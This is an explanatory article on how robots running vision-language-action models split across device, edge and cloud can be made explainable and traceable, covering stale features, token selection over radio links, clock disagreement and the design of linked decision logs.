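# Explaining and accounting for the actions of robots whose vision-language-action models run across device, edge and cloud

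## What is a distributed vision-language-action model?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks under human control. Many of these models are too large for the computer inside a robot or run too slowly on it, so part of the computation happens on other machines. A distributed VLA is any robot system whose actions depend on models, or parts of a model, running on more than one machine.

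Those machines are in three places. The device is the robot's own computer. An edge server is near the robot, for instance in the same building or at a mobile-phone base station. The cloud is a remote data centre. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three categories. But many engineers call the robot itself "the edge", and their papers on "edge-cloud" inference often involve only a robot and a data centre.

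Suppose a warehouse robot knocks a bottle off a shelf. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why the system produced that movement and not another. Traceability is the ability to link the movement to the images, model versions, messages and human approvals that produced it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain the action with evidence and bear its consequences. Any of these can exist without the others. A complete record might show which model version received which image without showing what in the image triggered the movement. The warehouse operator may have to pay for the bottle even if nobody can explain why it fell.

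### From image to movement

Most current VLA models have three parts: a vision encoder, a language-model backbone and an action head. Their sizes in π0 ("pi-zero"), a model that many research groups build on, are typical. The vision encoder has about 400 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. It converts each camera picture into 256 tokens, short arrays of numbers that each represent a patch of the picture. In the two-armed set-up that Jiang and colleagues analyse, three cameras yield 768 tokens and the instruction adds 32. The backbone, the largest part with 2 billion parameters, processes all 800 tokens together and so relates the words to what the cameras show. The action head, with 300 million parameters, turns the backbone's results into movements. Engineers call the arrays that pass between parts "features", and in a distributed system these may have to cross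 a network.

The action head predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. By default, a π0 chunk holds 50 movements, each with 14 numbers for the two arms, for a total of 700 numbers per prediction. The robot may execute the whole chunk or only its beginning before the next prediction takes over. Executing more of it gives smoother motion and fewer calls to the model, but the robot then reacts later when somebody moves the towel.

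Models differ in how they produce the numbers. Some divide the range of each joint into bins and represent each bin as an action token, so the backbone generates a movement one token at a time, as it would a sentence. OpenVLA, an open model with about 7.5 billion parameters, works this way. Others, such as π0, have a separate head that outputs continuous values using diffusion or a related method, flow matching. The head starts from random numbers and adjusts the whole chunk over several passes (ten in π0) to produce a usable trajectory.

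Generating a long chunk token by token is slow. Jiang and colleagues calculate that producing the 700 numbers this way takes 328 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 3 milliseconds using the diffusion head. Some newer token models are faster because they fill in many tokens per pass. The model in *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) outputs one second of movement at a time. Every half second it starts generating a new chunk from a fresh camera image, while the robot continues with the previous chunk.

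### Why designers split the work

Speed is the usual reason for distributing a model. In tests reported in *RoboECC* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one OpenVLA prediction took 1,119 milliseconds on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer made for robots. *EcoVLA* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for stable control in a changing scene at about ten updates a second.

The speed at which a chip can read the model's parameters from memory is a tighter limit than memory capacity. OpenVLA takes up about 14 gigabytes, and Orin boards come with 32 or 64. But the newer Jetson Thor can read only 270 gigabytes a second, compared with 8,000 for Nvidia's B100 data-centre processor. Jiang and colleagues use such figures to estimate that π0 could run 19 times a second on Thor and 314 times a second on the B100. A hypothetical version with 81 billion parameters would not fit on Thor, but it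 would run nearly ten times a second on the B100.

These estimates are upper limits on speed, because they assume that the hardware always runs at its rated speed. One carefully tuned implementation on a desktop graphics card reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. Untuned software can fall much further short. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 458 milliseconds on Thor for π0.5, the successor to π0, whereas the calculated best case for π0 on the same board is 53 milliseconds.

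The choice also depends on energy. A desktop card would cut those 458 milliseconds to 76, but its rated maximum is 450 watts against Thor's 130, a heavy load for a battery. However, a processor that draws more power can use less energy per movement if it finishes soon enough. Zhou and colleagues compared a desktop card with a Jetson Orin and found that the card was nearly ten times as fast and sometimes used less energy. Their system, EcoVLA, therefore estimates the time and energy needed for each way of dividing the model's stages between robot and edge server, and keeps switching to whichever yields the most movements per joule at the required control rate.

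### Four ways to distribute a decision

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a **cloud planner that calls a separate VLA**. A developer registers the robot's VLA or navigation software as a tool and streams video to the planner, which then calls the tools step by step (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). In one demonstration, it directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack. The planner outputs text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so other software has to produce the joint movements. The planner still affects what the robot does, because it uses the video to determine when one step ends and the next begins. It can misjudge this progress. In Google's evaluation, it assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress bands 57.4 per cent of the time. The VLA may run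 on the robot or on a server. Google DeepMind had already combined a reasoning model with a VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

**A cloud backbone with an action decoder on the robot** is split inference, which means running one model's computation for a single decision on two or more machines. The historical example is the first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a backbone in the cloud and a small decoder, which serves as the action head, on the robot's onboard computer. The team cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and the whole path from camera image to action chunk took about 250 milliseconds. The robot could still execute 50 movements a second because each chunk contained many movements. About a dozen movements fit into 250 milliseconds, so each chunk must contain at least that many for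 the robot to keep moving while it waits for the next one.

Jiang and colleagues doubt that this division benefits a model like π0. The action head in π0 uses intermediate results that the backbone has stored for every token, which must all reach the robot before the head can start. By their calculation, the transfer takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G. They found the split slower than running the whole model on the robot, except over a very fast wired network, and slower than running it on a server in every case. The split would work better with a decoder that needs less data from its backbone.

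In RoboECC, a system by Zheng and colleagues, the robot runs some layers of the VLA and the cloud runs the rest. (The paper calls the robot's own computer the "edge".) The software estimates the total delay for each possible cut between layers, picks the fastest within a limit on the cloud's workload, and moves the cut when the connection changes. In one example, the features at the chosen layer take up 102 kilobytes, which take 10 milliseconds to send on a good connection and 100 milliseconds when bandwidth falls to a tenth. The software then moves the cut to another layer that outputs a quarter as much data. Both machines keep a copy of the layers around the cut so that they don't have to send parameters back and forth.

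With an Orin on the robot and an A100 processor in the cloud, RoboECC cut OpenVLA's time per prediction from 1,119 to 354 milliseconds. Running the whole model in the cloud took 151 milliseconds, but that figure equals the cloud's computing time and appears to leave out network delay. RoboECC's gain over running everything in the cloud is a modestly lighter load on the data centre, which still holds 12.1 of the model's 14.1 gigabytes.

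Not every model benefits from a movable cut. In *Where Should Models Run?*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated OpenVLA split between a robot and an edge server under varying signal strength. Of the five cuts they compared, the same early one, inside the vision encoder, was best at all five signal strengths, because deeper cuts did not shrink the features enough to make up for the extra computation on the robot. They did not split the backbone that generates the action tokens, because a cut there would require a transfer for every token.

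**Cloud calls interleaved with a small local predictor.** VLA-ULAP, the system of Cao and colleagues, keeps the whole VLA on a remote server. Each chunk of actions comes from either the VLA or a local predictor with 7.4 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of the VLA in their physical trials. The predictor uses the current images and the robot's joint positions and most recent movements. It receives no features from the VLA, and the VLA does not check its output. The two take turns on a fixed schedule. With a local share of three quarters, each chunk from the VLA is followed by three from the predictor.

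Cao and colleagues ran 75 trials on each of two tasks, putting a ping-pong ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup. Calls to the VLA per successful run fell by 70 and 72 per cent, with no observed loss of success. The tasks were simple, and the predictor ran on a Mac during the trials, not on a robot's computer. Measured separately on a small Jetson board, each local prediction took 21 milliseconds and used 0.12 joules, compared with 289 milliseconds and 40 joules for the VLA on a workstation card. In simulation, across four pairings of model and benchmark, selected settings cut calls by 45 to 77 per cent and kept 95 to 98.5 per cent of the original success rate.

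The arrangements leave different evidence for anyone who later examines an action. A planner's tool calls are readable text. The features in split inference are arrays of numbers that mean little without the exact model that produced them. With VLA-ULAP, two successive chunks may come from different models, and the robot's movement may not show which model produced each chunk.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and models that stay on the robot

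Not all of Google DeepMind's robot models depend on the cloud. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a family of three models in July 2026. The planner, ER 2, is a remote service that developers reach through a programming interface, without needing special hardware. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a VLA that runs on the robot. The main VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, can control an entire humanoid, but neither the July announcement nor Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, specifies where it runs. A newer VLA followed in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable.

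Running a VLA on the robot removes the network from the control loop. Google DeepMind (2025) released its first model of this kind in June 2025, and Parada presents the 2026 version as suited to robots that must work without a connection. It typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. On one robot that the developers introduced only at this late stage of training, the new version had a success rate of 75.6 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for its predecessor. On another, the rates were 53.3 and 6.7 per cent. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes results competitive with larger models on tasks close to the training data, and weaknesses on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. Only selected testers have access to the model.

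Even a local VLA may become part of a distributed system. In the same model card, Google DeepMind recommends pairing VLA models with an embodied reasoning model as one layer of safety. If a developer uses ER 2, which is such a model, the robot's own computer generates the movements, while a data centre produces the plan and does part of the safety check.

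## Why is a split decision hard to reconstruct?

Suppose a robot arm clears a table with the help of a model in the cloud. Its camera captures a frame at 0 milliseconds, and the frame reaches the cloud at 70 milliseconds. At 180 milliseconds, a person moves a glass. At 400 milliseconds, the arm acts on features the cloud computed from the old frame and hits the glass.

An investigator would want to know which image the movement was based on, how much of that image the cloud received, which model chose the movement, and whether any machine had the glass's new position in time. If one computer had run one model, the investigator could find most of this in a single log with a single clock. Here the evidence is on several machines, and much of it disappears within a second unless someone has arranged to keep it.

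### Features older than the scene

In this example, the feature age, which is the time between capturing the image and taking the action that uses the feature, is 400 milliseconds. Many systems let the robot act on the latest feature it has received, because stopping to wait for each new one would make its movements jerky. The feature age therefore varies with network delay.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents CloudEdgeVLA, a system designed to tolerate delay between the cloud and the robot. A backbone with 7 billion parameters runs in the cloud and turns each image it receives, together with the instruction, into features h. On the robot, a small vision encoder turns the current image into features z, and an action head g combines these with the latest cloud features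 to predict the action, g(h, z). The cloud features come from an image some number of steps old, but that number is not an input to the action head.

To make this workable, training pairs each current frame with one from 1 to 20 steps earlier in the same recording. The network predicts the action twice, once with features from each frame, and the target both times is the human demonstrator's action at the current moment. Details that held only in the old frame, such as the gripper's exact position, are therefore of little use in the cloud features, while the task and the goal remain useful. Peng and colleagues note that the training encourages this division of labour but cannot guarantee it.

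They tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and drew the delay of each image at random between one step and a set maximum. They compared it with OpenVLA-OFT, a faster relative of OpenVLA, and with the method from *VLASH* (2025), which calculates where the arm will be when a late chunk arrives and plans from there. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, ten tasks that vary the layout of the objects:

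| Maximum delay (steps) | OpenVLA-OFT | VLASH | CloudEdgeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 60.0% | 93.6% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 89.6% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT's benchmark score falls from 98.4 to 10.6 per cent when images arrive up to ten steps late. Ten steps take half a second at the rate Nishio (2026) used for the same benchmark in *VLA Handover*.

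The comparison favours CloudEdgeVLA because it also received the current image. Further tests on LIBERO-Object, again with delays of up to ten steps, separate the effect of the image from that of the training. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 3.6 per cent of trials, and CloudEdgeVLA without the current image succeeded in 80.6 per cent. A version with the image but trained only on fresh features succeeded in 84.6 per cent, and the full system in 94.2 per cent.

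Peng and colleagues also had a real Franka arm put a toy bear in a box, with ten trials per condition. When they added one second of round-trip delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded eight times with a stationary target and seven times when the target moved by up to 10 centimetres during the reach. VLASH failed every time, although it matched CloudEdgeVLA without the added delay. Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but enough to show a gap this large.

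Tolerance of delay makes a robot's actions harder to investigate. The robot moves almost the same way with old and new features, so its motion gives little clue to their age. Peng and colleagues compared predictions at 80 moments from recorded tasks, and features 20 steps old changed CloudEdgeVLA's predicted movements by an average of 0.047 on a normalised scale, against 0.423 for OpenVLA-OFT. If the arm that hit the glass used this design, the current image at 400 milliseconds showed the glass in its new place, but the old feature may have outweighed it, or the head may have failed for some other reason. An investigator would have to run the head again with the saved image and a fresh feature to find out.

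Where a server returns whole chunks, the same question arises about the image behind each movement. Nishio puts the upper limit on that image's age at the delay of the request plus the time the robot spends executing the part of the chunk it uses. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and ten movements of 0.05 seconds each, no movement depends on an image more than 0.75 seconds old. If the robot requests a chunk only every 50 movements, the limit is 2.75 seconds.

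Advice about what to do next can last much longer. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that requests such advice from a cloud model. A recommendation to change lanes stays valid for up to five seconds, and the manoeuvre may then last eight, so the car can still be acting on advice that is 13 seconds old.

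### What the radio link leaves out

A frame saved on the robot shows everything the camera captured, which may be far more than the cloud received. Liu, Poe and colleagues (2026), in *ComVLA*, describe a robot that turns two camera views into 512 image tokens and sends only as many as the radio channel can carry. To rank them, the software finds the image token that best matches each piece of the instruction and gives it one vote. The robot then sends the K* tokens with the most votes:

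K* = ⌊η · W · T · log₂(1 + SNR) / (D · B)⌋

The numerator is the number of bits the channel can carry in one control step. W is the bandwidth, T the length of the step, SNR the signal strength relative to noise, and η the share of the theoretical capacity the link achieves in practice. The denominator is the size of one token, D numbers of B bits each. The brackets mean rounding down.

Liu and colleagues use a bandwidth of 20 megahertz and steps of 50 milliseconds. Each token has 2,176 8-bit numbers, or 17,408 bits. They do not specify η, so this calculation assumes 0.5. At 5 decibels, the signal is 3.16 times as strong as the noise, the logarithm is 2.06, and the channel carries about 1.03 million bits per step, enough for 59 tokens. At 0 decibels, the signal and noise are equally strong, the logarithm is 1, and only 28 tokens fit.

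On LIBERO, the model succeeded in 96.9 per cent of trials with all 512 tokens and 95.4 per cent with 32. With 16 it succeeded in only 34.4 per cent, and on the Object tasks its success rate fell from 97.0 to 0.2 per cent. Under the same assumption about η, a loss of about four decibels would reduce the number of tokens the link can carry from 32 to 16. Liu and colleagues, who emulated the radio channel, attribute the weaker results on an unsteady channel to brief dips in signal quality that push the number of tokens into this range. An investigator could therefore learn little about the step in which the arm hit the glass from the average signal quality during the task.

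Suppose the instruction was to pick up a plate. The tokens that show the glass might get no votes, and on a weak link the robot would not send them. The saved frame would then show the glass, even though the cloud model never received those tokens. If the instruction is short, some of the tokens the robot does send may also have no votes, and which of these it sends depends on how the sorting software breaks ties. Only a record of the tokens sent, or of their positions in the image, would show what reached the cloud.

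Other systems change the form of the data. *AVERY* (Bhattacharjya, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system for disaster response that answers questions about a scene and outlines objects in it, but does not produce movements. The system's controller switches between three levels of compression as bandwidth changes, with packets of 2.92, 1.35 or 0.83 megabytes. The outlines are 84.4 per cent accurate with the largest packets and 80.7 per cent with the smallest. Each level has its own trained encoder and decoder, so a saved packet is of little use without the matching decoder. RoboECC's features also change shape when it moves its cut. In the example from Zheng and colleagues, they go from 17 rows of 3,072 numbers to 17 rows of 768. An investigator would need to know where the cut was at that moment to interpret either array.

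### Successive movements from different decisions

Even with the right image and tokens, the chunk the model computed from them may differ from what the arm did. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example in which each chunk contains 12 movements. The robot captures a new image at step 5, and the next chunk takes four steps to compute. Meanwhile, the arm executes movements 5 to 8 from the first chunk. The second chunk also begins with movements for steps 5 to 8, but the arm has already completed those steps, so the robot skips those movements and uses movements 9 to 16.

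On a slow connection, the robot skips more of each chunk. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) estimates that π0 on a slow cloud server reached over 4G would deliver each chunk 273 milliseconds late. At 50 movements a second, the first 13 movements in the chunk would be out of date on arrival. *SmoothRL* (2026) points out that when the model generates a chunk, nobody yet knows which part of it the robot will execute. The server's copy of a chunk is therefore a poor record of how the robot moved.

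*ActECC* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of each chunk the robot executes according to the arm's motion. The backbone runs in the cloud, and the movements are generated on the robot. Software on the robot adds up the arm's speed and acceleration since the last image and estimates how long the current chunk will remain usable before the total reaches a limit. It then requests an update as late as it safely can. For example, if the chunk will remain usable for another 600 milliseconds, an update takes 350 milliseconds and the safety margin is 50 milliseconds, the robot waits 200 milliseconds before sending the request.

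When the new chunk arrives, the software matches its timestamps to the current time. It keeps the movements the robot is already committed to, discards new movements whose time has passed, and replaces the rest of the old chunk. An arm movement that looks like a single swing can therefore begin with one decision and end with another. If a new chunk had taken over at 390 milliseconds, the movement just before the collision and the one that hit the glass would have come from different images.

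In simulation with π0.5 and a Jetson Thor, ActECC cut cloud calls per task from 21.4 to 11.8, compared with fixed-length chunks. The arm's average deviation from human demonstrations fell from 66.0 to 61.4 millimetres. Across two models and two robot computers, the time per movement fell by 19 to 27 per cent. Zheng and colleagues measured deviation instead of success, and an arm can stray by centimetres and still finish its task. With about half as many calls, each cloud response governs more of the motion, so losing one record leaves a larger gap.

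Some software merges chunks, such as the control loop in *SmolVLA* (2025), which combines the old and new movements wherever both cover the same time step. One movement can therefore come from two decisions. The loop also drops a new image if the arm's joints have barely moved since the last one, unless the robot has run out of movements. This check compares only joint positions, not the images, so if the arm had paused while the person moved the glass, the robot might never have sent the frame that showed it.

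Another method, one of four that Agouzoul tested, fixes the start of the new chunk to match the movements already under way and generates the rest to fit. To replay that chunk, an investigator needs part of the previous one, which in turn depends on the one before it. Another of the four leaves the chunk unchanged but adds a correction from a small extra network at every control step, so the VLA's output is only one part of each movement.

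### Silent changes of model

Many robots have a small onboard model for times when the server is slow or unnecessary. In Nishio's VLA Handover, the robot starts with its small VLA and passes control to a large one on a server when the small one seems likely to fail. The switch is a distinct event that the software could easily log.

Nishio compared this with a simpler scheme in which the robot queries the large model on the server at fixed intervals, executes each chunk it returns, and goes back to the small model when the chunk runs out. With a query every 100 steps and a delay of five, the large model would control about 45 of every 100 steps and the small one the other 55. A late reply would keep the small model in control for longer, without any alarm or visible break in the motion. Which model was in control matters when explaining a failure, because on LIBERO's long tasks the small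 model succeeded in 35.0 per cent of trials and the large one in 93.2 per cent.

A fixed schedule is easier to reconstruct. VLA-ULAP always starts with a call to the remote VLA, so anyone who knows the local predictor's share can work out which model produced each chunk by counting. But the predictor of Cao and colleagues is guided by recent movements, which can come from either model, so a mistake by the VLA can influence a chunk that the predictor produces.

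Sometimes two components command the same action. Ma and colleagues simulated a car with automatic emergency braking as well as onboard and cloud models. If a decision based on either model had already commanded braking as hard as the emergency system would, they attributed the braking to that decision and did not count an emergency activation. This rule is sensible, but a team using a different one could have reported different causes for the same stops.

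### Clocks that disagree

Suppose the cloud's clock is 150 milliseconds fast. The frame reaches the cloud at 70 milliseconds, but the cloud's log records its arrival at 220. When the log is compared with the robot's records, the frame seems to have arrived after the person moved the glass at 180. An investigator could then blame the cloud model's judgement, thinking it had the new position and failed to use it, when it had only the old one.

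Machines can estimate the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages. The robot records when it sends a request and when it receives the reply, which contains the cloud's time. The estimate assumes that the cloud read its clock at the midpoint of the round trip. If the request takes 70 milliseconds and the reply 30, the request's corrected arrival time would be 50 milliseconds after sending instead of 70, which is accurate enough to place it before the glass moved. But clocks drift, so a measurement made the next day may not apply to the moment of the collision.

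A system can also order events without an accurate clock. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines an order based on which events can influence which others. Events on the same machine follow that machine's own sequence. Sending a message precedes receiving it. If event A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C. If these rules do not connect two events, neither precedes the other.

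In the glass example, the robot captured the frame at 0 milliseconds and sent it to the cloud, which computed the feature and returned it to the robot before the robot moved. The first frame that shows the glass in its new place comes later in the robot's own sequence. If the feature carries the number of its source frame, the investigator can conclude that it contained no information about the glass having moved, whatever arrival time the cloud's clock recorded.

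Capture and action both happen on the robot, so the robot's clock alone gives the feature age of 400 milliseconds, and the cloud's clock doesn't affect it either. In ActECC's scheduler, Zheng and colleagues likewise use a single clock on the robot to time each update from request to finished chunk.

Causal order is a partial remedy because it covers only events that the machines record. In Lamport's example, a person sends a request from one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who sends a second request. The computers may put the second request first because they have no record of the phone call. The movement of the glass is also outside the system until a camera captures it. If the only camera that captures it hangs from the ceiling and has no connection to the robot, the investigator must compare clocks again. Even a complete causal order shows only what could have influenced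 the robot's movement, and that includes both the current image on the robot and the old feature, since both preceded the collision.

### Records in several hands

Different companies may own the machines involved in a decision. Ma and colleagues ran the car's onboard model themselves but used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the cloud adviser. They could log each recommendation and how long it took to arrive, but customers of such a service do not see the computation behind its answers.

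After the collision with the glass, the robot's operator might have the camera frames, and a network company might have the transmission records. The cloud host might have the time of arrival, and the model's developer might have the details of the version that ran. The law may not require them to keep these records. If the operator deletes its frames after a day and the cloud host keeps its logs for a month, only the arrival time of 220 milliseconds will remain after the first day, with nothing to show that it is wrong.

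### The connection as a recording point

Splitting a model can also help an investigator. On a single computer, software normally discards the model's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A split model sends some of them over a connection, where other software can copy them.

The messages between robot and server are often simple. In its remote mode, the robot in *Pixel* (2026) sends prepared camera images and the instruction to a server, which returns an action chunk. When the connection opens, the server also sends the input and output specifications of the model in use. The robot itself queues the movements and controls the motors. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes similar exchanges in openpi and LeRobot, two software packages for running robot models. A recorder on the robot could save what the robot sent and received and which movements the arm executed,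 all timestamped by the same clock.

Compression makes such records smaller. ComVLA's 32 tokens take up 68 kilobytes per step, or about 4.9 gigabytes an hour at 20 steps a second, compared with 78 gigabytes for all 512 tokens. Selecting tokens may remove the glass from the cloud's input, but it also makes saving that exact input practical.

Peng and colleagues call the robot-side part of CloudEdgeVLA "auditable". A small network on the robot does the final computation, and software could save its inputs at every step. But they did not test whether an auditor could reconstruct a failure from those inputs, and the control loop works without recording how old each feature is. They write that real deployments need timestamped features and a local fallback model for long disconnections. Timestamps would show each feature's age, but switching to the fallback would be another change of model to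 record.

In the car that Ma and colleagues studied, the cloud model only gives advice. Local software checks that the advice is recent, sufficiently confident and physically feasible, and only local controllers steer and brake. Ma and colleagues used a log with ten entries a second to reconstruct one drive past roadworks, in which the car stopped, the software accepted advice to change lanes, and the car passed the closure. But the cloud model's answers and response times varied from run to run, so they could not repeat a drive exactly with only the network delay changed. They therefore could not tell from the log whether the car would have acted differently on a faster connection.

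## What should a decision log record?

A decision log links an executed action to the inputs, model versions, messages and approvals that produced it. After the arm has hit the glass, an investigator will want to know what each machine received, which models ran, what they output, how the arm moved and who could have stopped it. These questions are a better guide to what the log should record than how easy the data is to collect. A continuous video of the table, for instance, would leave most of them unanswered.

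### From questions to fields

If the robot sends the cloud only some of its image tokens, as in ComVLA, the log should record their number and positions. Signal strength at the time of sending is not enough to infer the number, because the robot may have chosen it from an older channel measurement. Liu and colleagues found that success hardly fell when that measurement was up to 200 milliseconds old, so a robot can work well even when the number of tokens does not match the current signal. The log should also record the times of capture, sending and receipt, which clock supplied each time, and how large the error could be.

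A decision log needs a separate field for feature age because control software such as Peng and colleagues' can run without tracking it. If the cloud returned the source frame's number with each feature, the robot could look up when the frame was captured and calculate the feature's age.

The log should record the version of every part of the model on every machine, and the numerical precision, so that an investigator can establish which model ran. Precision matters because the same model and image can lead to a different movement if the software rounds more coarsely. For example, sending 32 tokens as 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers cut ComVLA's success rate from 95.4 to 67.3 per cent. For models such as π0 that start from random numbers, the log can hold either the random-number generator's seed, which takes a few bytes but works only with the same generator, or the numbers themselves, which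 take about 2.8 kilobytes for a chunk of 700.

When another company runs one of the models, the robot's operator can record only what it sends to that model and what it gets back. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for hiring software that covers whether logs contain the requests sent to external AI components, the components' outputs, and their identifiers or versions. The same items would suit the log of a robot that takes advice from a commercial cloud model.

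For outputs, the log should record the action chunk, the executed movement's position in it, and any changes safety software made afterward. It should also record whether a fallback model was in control, and both the commanded and the measured motion. If the system reported a confidence score, the log should include it and the version of the calibration method used.

Some designs also record the options that the robot rejected. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse robot that stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. Its log records why it stopped and that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. Software that scores a list of options can easily produce such entries. A VLA usually produces only one chunk of actions, so this field would stay empty unless developers had the model generate several chunks and choose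 among them.

Temel reports that 98.1 per cent of 500 simulated decisions had a complete record of the action, the alternatives and the reason, but also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent. Temel chose the rates at which the simulation inserted logging failures, so neither figure predicts how reliable such a log would be on a real robot.

On recording human actions, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, that logs of security-critical actions should contain the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and its outcome. For a robot, it would also help to record what the person's screen showed and how old that image was. The log should record identity carefully, because a click from an operator's account proves only that somebody used the account. *NovaFabric*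 (2026), which describes a recorder for software agents, promises audit records "that do not overstate who acted".

### The glass collision in log entries

Suppose the robot works like CloudEdgeVLA. It captures a frame every 50 milliseconds but sends a new one only after the previous reply arrives. The cloud's clock is again 150 milliseconds fast. The table lists the main entries in the order the events actually happened.

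| Machine and its clock | Log entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Device, 0 ms | Captures frame 0. Sends 32 tokens and their positions as decision D7 | Which parts of the image left the robot? |
| Cloud, 220 ms | Receives 32 tokens for D7 | Did they all arrive, and when? |
| Device, 200 ms | Captures frame 200. Does not send it | When did a camera first show the glass in its new place? |
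| Cloud, 420 ms | Sends feature for D7. Parent: frame 0. Backbone version 3.2, 8-bit tokens | Which model ran, and on which image? |
| Device, 300 ms | Receives feature for D7. Sends frame 300 as D8 | When could the robot first use the feature? |
| Device, 400 ms | Executes movement D7-3. Parents: feature D7, frame 350. Feature age 400 ms. Action head version 1.4, no random input. First movement of its chunk. Confidence 0.93, calibration version 2 | What produced the movement? |
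| Device, 400 ms | Safety software: no change. Fallback model: off. Operator: no approval requested, no stop command | Did anyone or anything intervene? |
| Device, 410 ms | Arm within 1 mm of commanded position. Sudden rise in force at the wrist | Did the arm follow the command? |

The decision identifier D7 starts on the robot, goes to the cloud with the tokens and comes back with the feature. The suffix in D7-3 marks the third movement that used this feature.

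The cloud's fast clock again puts the arrival of D7 too late, but the log contains enough information to correct the error. The cloud held D7 for 200 milliseconds by its own clock, and the robot waited 300 milliseconds for the reply, so the two network trips took 100 milliseconds in total. The tokens therefore arrived between 0 and 100 milliseconds on the robot's clock, before the person moved the glass at 180 milliseconds. The log should keep this whole range, because the midpoint of 50 milliseconds alone would look more exact than it is.

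The investigator can now rule out several causes. The cloud computed D7 from an image that showed the glass in its old place. The arm followed its command, so the motors were not at fault. Frame 300 showed the new position, but the reply to D8 had not yet arrived. The robot itself had frame 350, which also showed the glass, but the action head still produced a movement that hit it. To run the head again, the investigator needs version 1.4, the feature from D7 and frame 350, all of which the log identifies.

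The operator's entry is weaker evidence because it shows that nobody stopped the arm without showing whether anybody had time to. The collision came only 220 milliseconds after the person moved, too soon for most people to notice the danger and press a button.

### Linking the records

Without the identifiers and parent references, the log would show when events happened but not how they were related. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the literal requirements of a recording rule and still fail to support human oversight if it omits the relations between its entries.

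Software companies already link records this way to follow a web request through many servers, a practice called distributed tracing. The request carries an identifier, and each server records that identifier and the identifier of the step that called the server, known as the parent. A tracing record normally has one parent, but movement D7-3 has two, and a movement that blends two chunks has at least two.

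A node in a provenance graph can have any number of parents. PROV, the provenance standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or generates data, and an agent is the person, organisation or software responsible. In the glass example, frame 0, the feature and the movement are entities. The runs of the backbone and the action head are activities, and the cloud host and the robot's operator are agents.

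*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI systems that call models and tools. It links each model call to its prompt, the model's name and settings, the response and where the call ran. The paper's example is a system for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors beside the printer record each layer, a supercomputer predicts the results of several options for the next layer, and GPT-4o, running in the cloud, picks one. Each choice affects later layers, so one error can spread through the whole part.

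With the graph, Souza and colleagues could trace a bad choice back to the sensor data and forward to every later layer it affected. A robot company could use the forward search to list every movement across a fleet that relied on a faulty backbone version. But Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a mock version of the planned workflow, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished. The format can store the version history of models and tools, but their software did not yet record it.

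A different design suits systems in which a planner keeps an explicit description of the scene. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) stores this description as a series of numbered revisions. Each revision lists objects, relations such as "on the table", the confidence in them, and the observations that support them. To change the description, a program submits an update naming the revision it started from. The software creates a new revision if that one is still current, and otherwise rejects the update as out of date.

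If the log records which revision the planner used for each decision, a reader can tell whether the planner lacked information or planned badly. Suppose revision 41 has the glass to the left of a plate, and revision 42 has it to the right. If the planner used revision 41, it had the old position. If it used revision 42, it had the new position and still produced a path through the glass.

Li's design has limits for a distributed VLA. Its first version assumes that only one program writes to the log, but in a distributed system several machines would. Most VLA models also keep no list of objects, so a revision number could describe what a cloud planner used but not what the VLA did with its camera images. Li tested the bookkeeping on 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, recording 50 of about 760 frames in each. Replaying the recorded updates in order gave the correct final state every time.

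### Black boxes for robots

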